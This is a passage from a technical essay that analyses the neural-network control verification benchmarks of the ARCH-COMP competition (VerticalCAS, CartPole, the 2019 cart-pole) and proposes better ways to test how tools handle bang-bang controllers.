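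A falsified instance is also not a near collision. The problem's description defines a near mid-air collision as less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, but the property checks only the vertical part. The ten readings end with τ at 15, so every recorded violation happens at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer studied a more relevant measure for the same system, which is how far apart the aircraft are when they lose horizontal separation.

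Some verdicts have changed between competitions. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) named VerticalCAS as the only problem with a bang-bang output and counted two of the three tools as successful on it. One was evidently JuliaReach, which had run ten simulations and found a violation. The other, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University based on star sets, had found the loop unsafe at all four descent rates under both strategies. In 2024, with the same printed initial set and property, NNV verified three instances, the same three as CORA and CROWN-Reach. Only the 2024 results agree with the hand calculation, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not explain the change. The cause may be an error in the early implementation or a different version of the networks.

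### CartPole and the control period

In the CartPole benchmark, added to the competition in 2024, the network reads the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angular velocity, and the sine and cosine of the pole's angle. The plant's equations use the network's output f directly, with no threshold or argmax in between, so the control is not bang-bang, unlike in the two-action cart-pole from an earlier edition of the competition.

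The description gives neither the network's layers nor its output range, but the property itself rules out a controller with two equal and opposite actions. Near the upright position, and ignoring friction, the pole obeys

x4' ≈ 30.6 x3 − 6.25 f,

where x3 is the angle in radians and x4 the angular velocity. Between 8 and 10 seconds, x3 and x4 must both stay within 0.001 of zero. An output of 1, held for one control period of 0.02 seconds, changes x4 by about 0.125, which is more than 60 times the width of the permitted band. To stay inside the band, the output has to be smaller than about 0.02 in every period.

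Earlier in the run, the output has to be much larger. CORA's proof covers poles that start at an angle of 0.04 and are still tipping further. The network must at some point output at least 0.2 to bring such a pole back. The same controller's outputs therefore differ in strength by a factor of ten. Its activation functions are also continuous, so CartPole tests a continuous controller, even if the output saturates at large angles.

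The results are poor. In 2026, CORA took 227 seconds to complete its proof for an initial set reduced to 40% of its original width. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown", and the other two tools have no listed result. NNV also returned "unknown" in 2024.

Only GoTube, which took part in 2024 but not in the following two years, verified the whole initial set. GoTube solves a global optimisation problem for each time step to find how far trajectories from the initial set can spread. Like DeepNNC, it avoids carrying the error of one enclosure into the next. However, its guarantee is statistical. The computed tube contains all the trajectories with a chosen confidence, which was 90% in the competition, so the method may produce a tube that misses some trajectories up to one time in ten. GoTube verified 16 properties in 2024, and its guarantee would be compatible with one or two false proofs among them.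 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the results impressive but warn that a comparison with the four sound tools may not be fair.

In both 2024 and 2026, the organisers attributed CartPole's difficulty to its short control period, which gives it 500 periods, ten times as many as any other problem. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately from two other features of the problem. First, the plant is unstable. If a tool loses the link between the pole's angle and the network's response, an error in the angle doubles about every eighth of a second, however often the network reads the state. Second, the target is only a hundredth of the initial width in position and angle. Testing the same plant and property with control periods of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 seconds, using a controller that works at all three, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the period.

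### The two-action problems that disappeared

The first edition included a true bang-bang problem, a cart-pole pushed with a force of +10 or −10. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) lists no result for NNV on this problem and gives the "hybrid (bang-bang) nature" of the controller as the reason. It also lists no result for Sherlock and gives no reason, but Sherlock's method may explain it. Sherlock replaced each controller with a low-degree polynomial plus an error range, and on the other four problems the errors were between 0.03 and 0.12. By the half-jump bound, any such polynomial for the cart-pole has an error of at least 10, as large as the force itself, on a set that the switching surface crosses.

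Verisig reported a result for the cart-pole, but it does not support ReLU networks. According to the 2024 account of that first year, the ReLU controllers in two instances were replaced with tanh versions to suit one of the tools. These instances were probably Verisig's two problems, cruise control and the cart-pole. If so, its cart-pole result is for a different network from the one the other tools were given.

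The cart-pole specification also included an impossible requirement, that the pole reach an angle of exactly zero and stay there. A sampled controller that always pushes left or right with a force of 10 cannot hold it there, because either push makes an upright pole at rest start to fall. The other requirements were reasonable. For at least 12 seconds, the cart had to stay within 2.4 of the centre and the pole within 15 degrees of vertical.

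The 2021 competition used the same seven problems as the 2020 one, and the cart-pole was not among them, so it appeared in only one edition.

Another 2019 problem used a three-dimensional plant for which earlier researchers had designed a sliding-mode controller, which deliberately switches to keep the state on a chosen surface. The competition instead used a network that had learned from a model predictive controller, so the discontinuity was gone. Sherlock approximated this network with a degree-2 polynomial, with an error of at most 0.09, and proved in 41 seconds that the loop reaches its target. The original switching controller would have been a much harder test for the same method. This problem was also no longer in the competition by 2021.

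The early quadrotor with eight discrete actions was never in the competition. It appeared in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* and in the Verisig study. None of the five problems in 2019 or the seven in 2020 and 2021 included a quadrotor.

The quadrotor in the current set shares little with it except the name. Its network has sigmoid hidden layers and an identity output layer, so its commands vary continuously. The task is to climb to an altitude of about 1 and stay there. Verification is difficult because the plant has twelve dimensions and the initial set is large. JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers shrank the initial ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

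VerticalCAS has been the competition's only benchmark with a discontinuous controller since 2021, and its instances avoid the discontinuity. Since at least 2021, the organisers have discussed adding plants that are themselves hybrid automata, but none of the twelve current problems has one. Such plants would test how tools handle guard crossings, but not guards defined by a trained network.

### What a discriminating benchmark would contain

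A useful bang-bang benchmark has to define the loop completely, including the action at an exact tie, the units, whether the property applies between readings or only at them, and the timing. CartPole's description gives the controller a "latency" of 0.02 seconds. The tools treat this as a control period, but it could equally mean a delay between reading the state and acting on it, and the two interpretations define different loops for a controller whose output jumps.

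The reachable set must cross the switching surface, preferably many times. The organisers could check this by simulating trajectories from the same initial set and counting the periods in which they receive different actions. On such an instance, CROWN-Reach's uniqueness check would fail, and a tool would have to enclose the jump, branch, or cut.

Adding continuous versions of a bang-bang benchmark would show whether a tool fails because of the jump in the controller's output. The plant, network and initial set could stay the same while the last step changes from −tanh(N) to −tanh(10N), then −tanh(100N), and finally −sign(N). If a tool succeeds on the first two and fails on the third, the steeper slope is enough to make it fail, even without a jump. Each version needs its own property with a known answer and a similar margin, because changing the controller can make a true property false.

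Properties can also separate the methods from each other. In the running example, let the cart start at rest between −0.1 and 0.3, with a control period of 0.1 seconds. Both of the following properties are true:

| Property | Box that allows every action | Whole-set branching, no splitting | Exact cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 0.2 s, no cart moves right faster than 0.15 | unknown | verified | verified |
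| At 0.2 s, no cart to the left of 0.05 moves left faster than 0.15 | unknown | unknown | verified |

Splitting the initial set does not help the box method with either property, but it makes whole-set branching work on the second once the cells are narrower than about 0.03. The benchmark set should also include a false property that a better controller could satisfy. One example is a limit of 0.15 on leftward speed during the first 0.2 seconds. Under this controller, carts that start to the right of 0.105 reach a leftward speed of 0.2, and a gentler controller would keep them slower.

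A double integrator run for two control periods is only a unit test. For a realistic problem, the organisers could bring back the 2019 cart-pole, add a rule for ties, state the control period and keep only the limits on position and angle. With a reading every 0.02 seconds, a 12-second run has 600 readings, so a tool could not list every action sequence and would have to merge branches or find an invariant. Bacci and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both proved some cart-pole controllers of this kind safe, so the task is not hopeless. Both groups used discrete-time plants, and the competition already defines a discrete-time version of its continuous plants. Keeping the continuous plant as a separate instance would show how much harder the motion between readings makes the proof.

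VerticalCAS needs only a new specification. The initial set could span several hundred feet and a range of climb rates, so that different states receive different advisories from the start. The pilot could choose any permitted acceleration, and the run could continue until τ reaches zero, with the 100-foot limit applying only at that point. The organisers would also have to exclude initial states from which no advisory could prevent a violation. They can identify these with a calculation like the one in the table of separations.

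Finally, besides the verdict and time, the results should include the number of periods with more than one possible action, the largest number of sets in memory and the number of merges. These counts would show how a tool handled the jump. In the current VerticalCAS proofs, CROWN-Reach would report zero periods with more than one possible action, so readers could see that the argmax had played no part.
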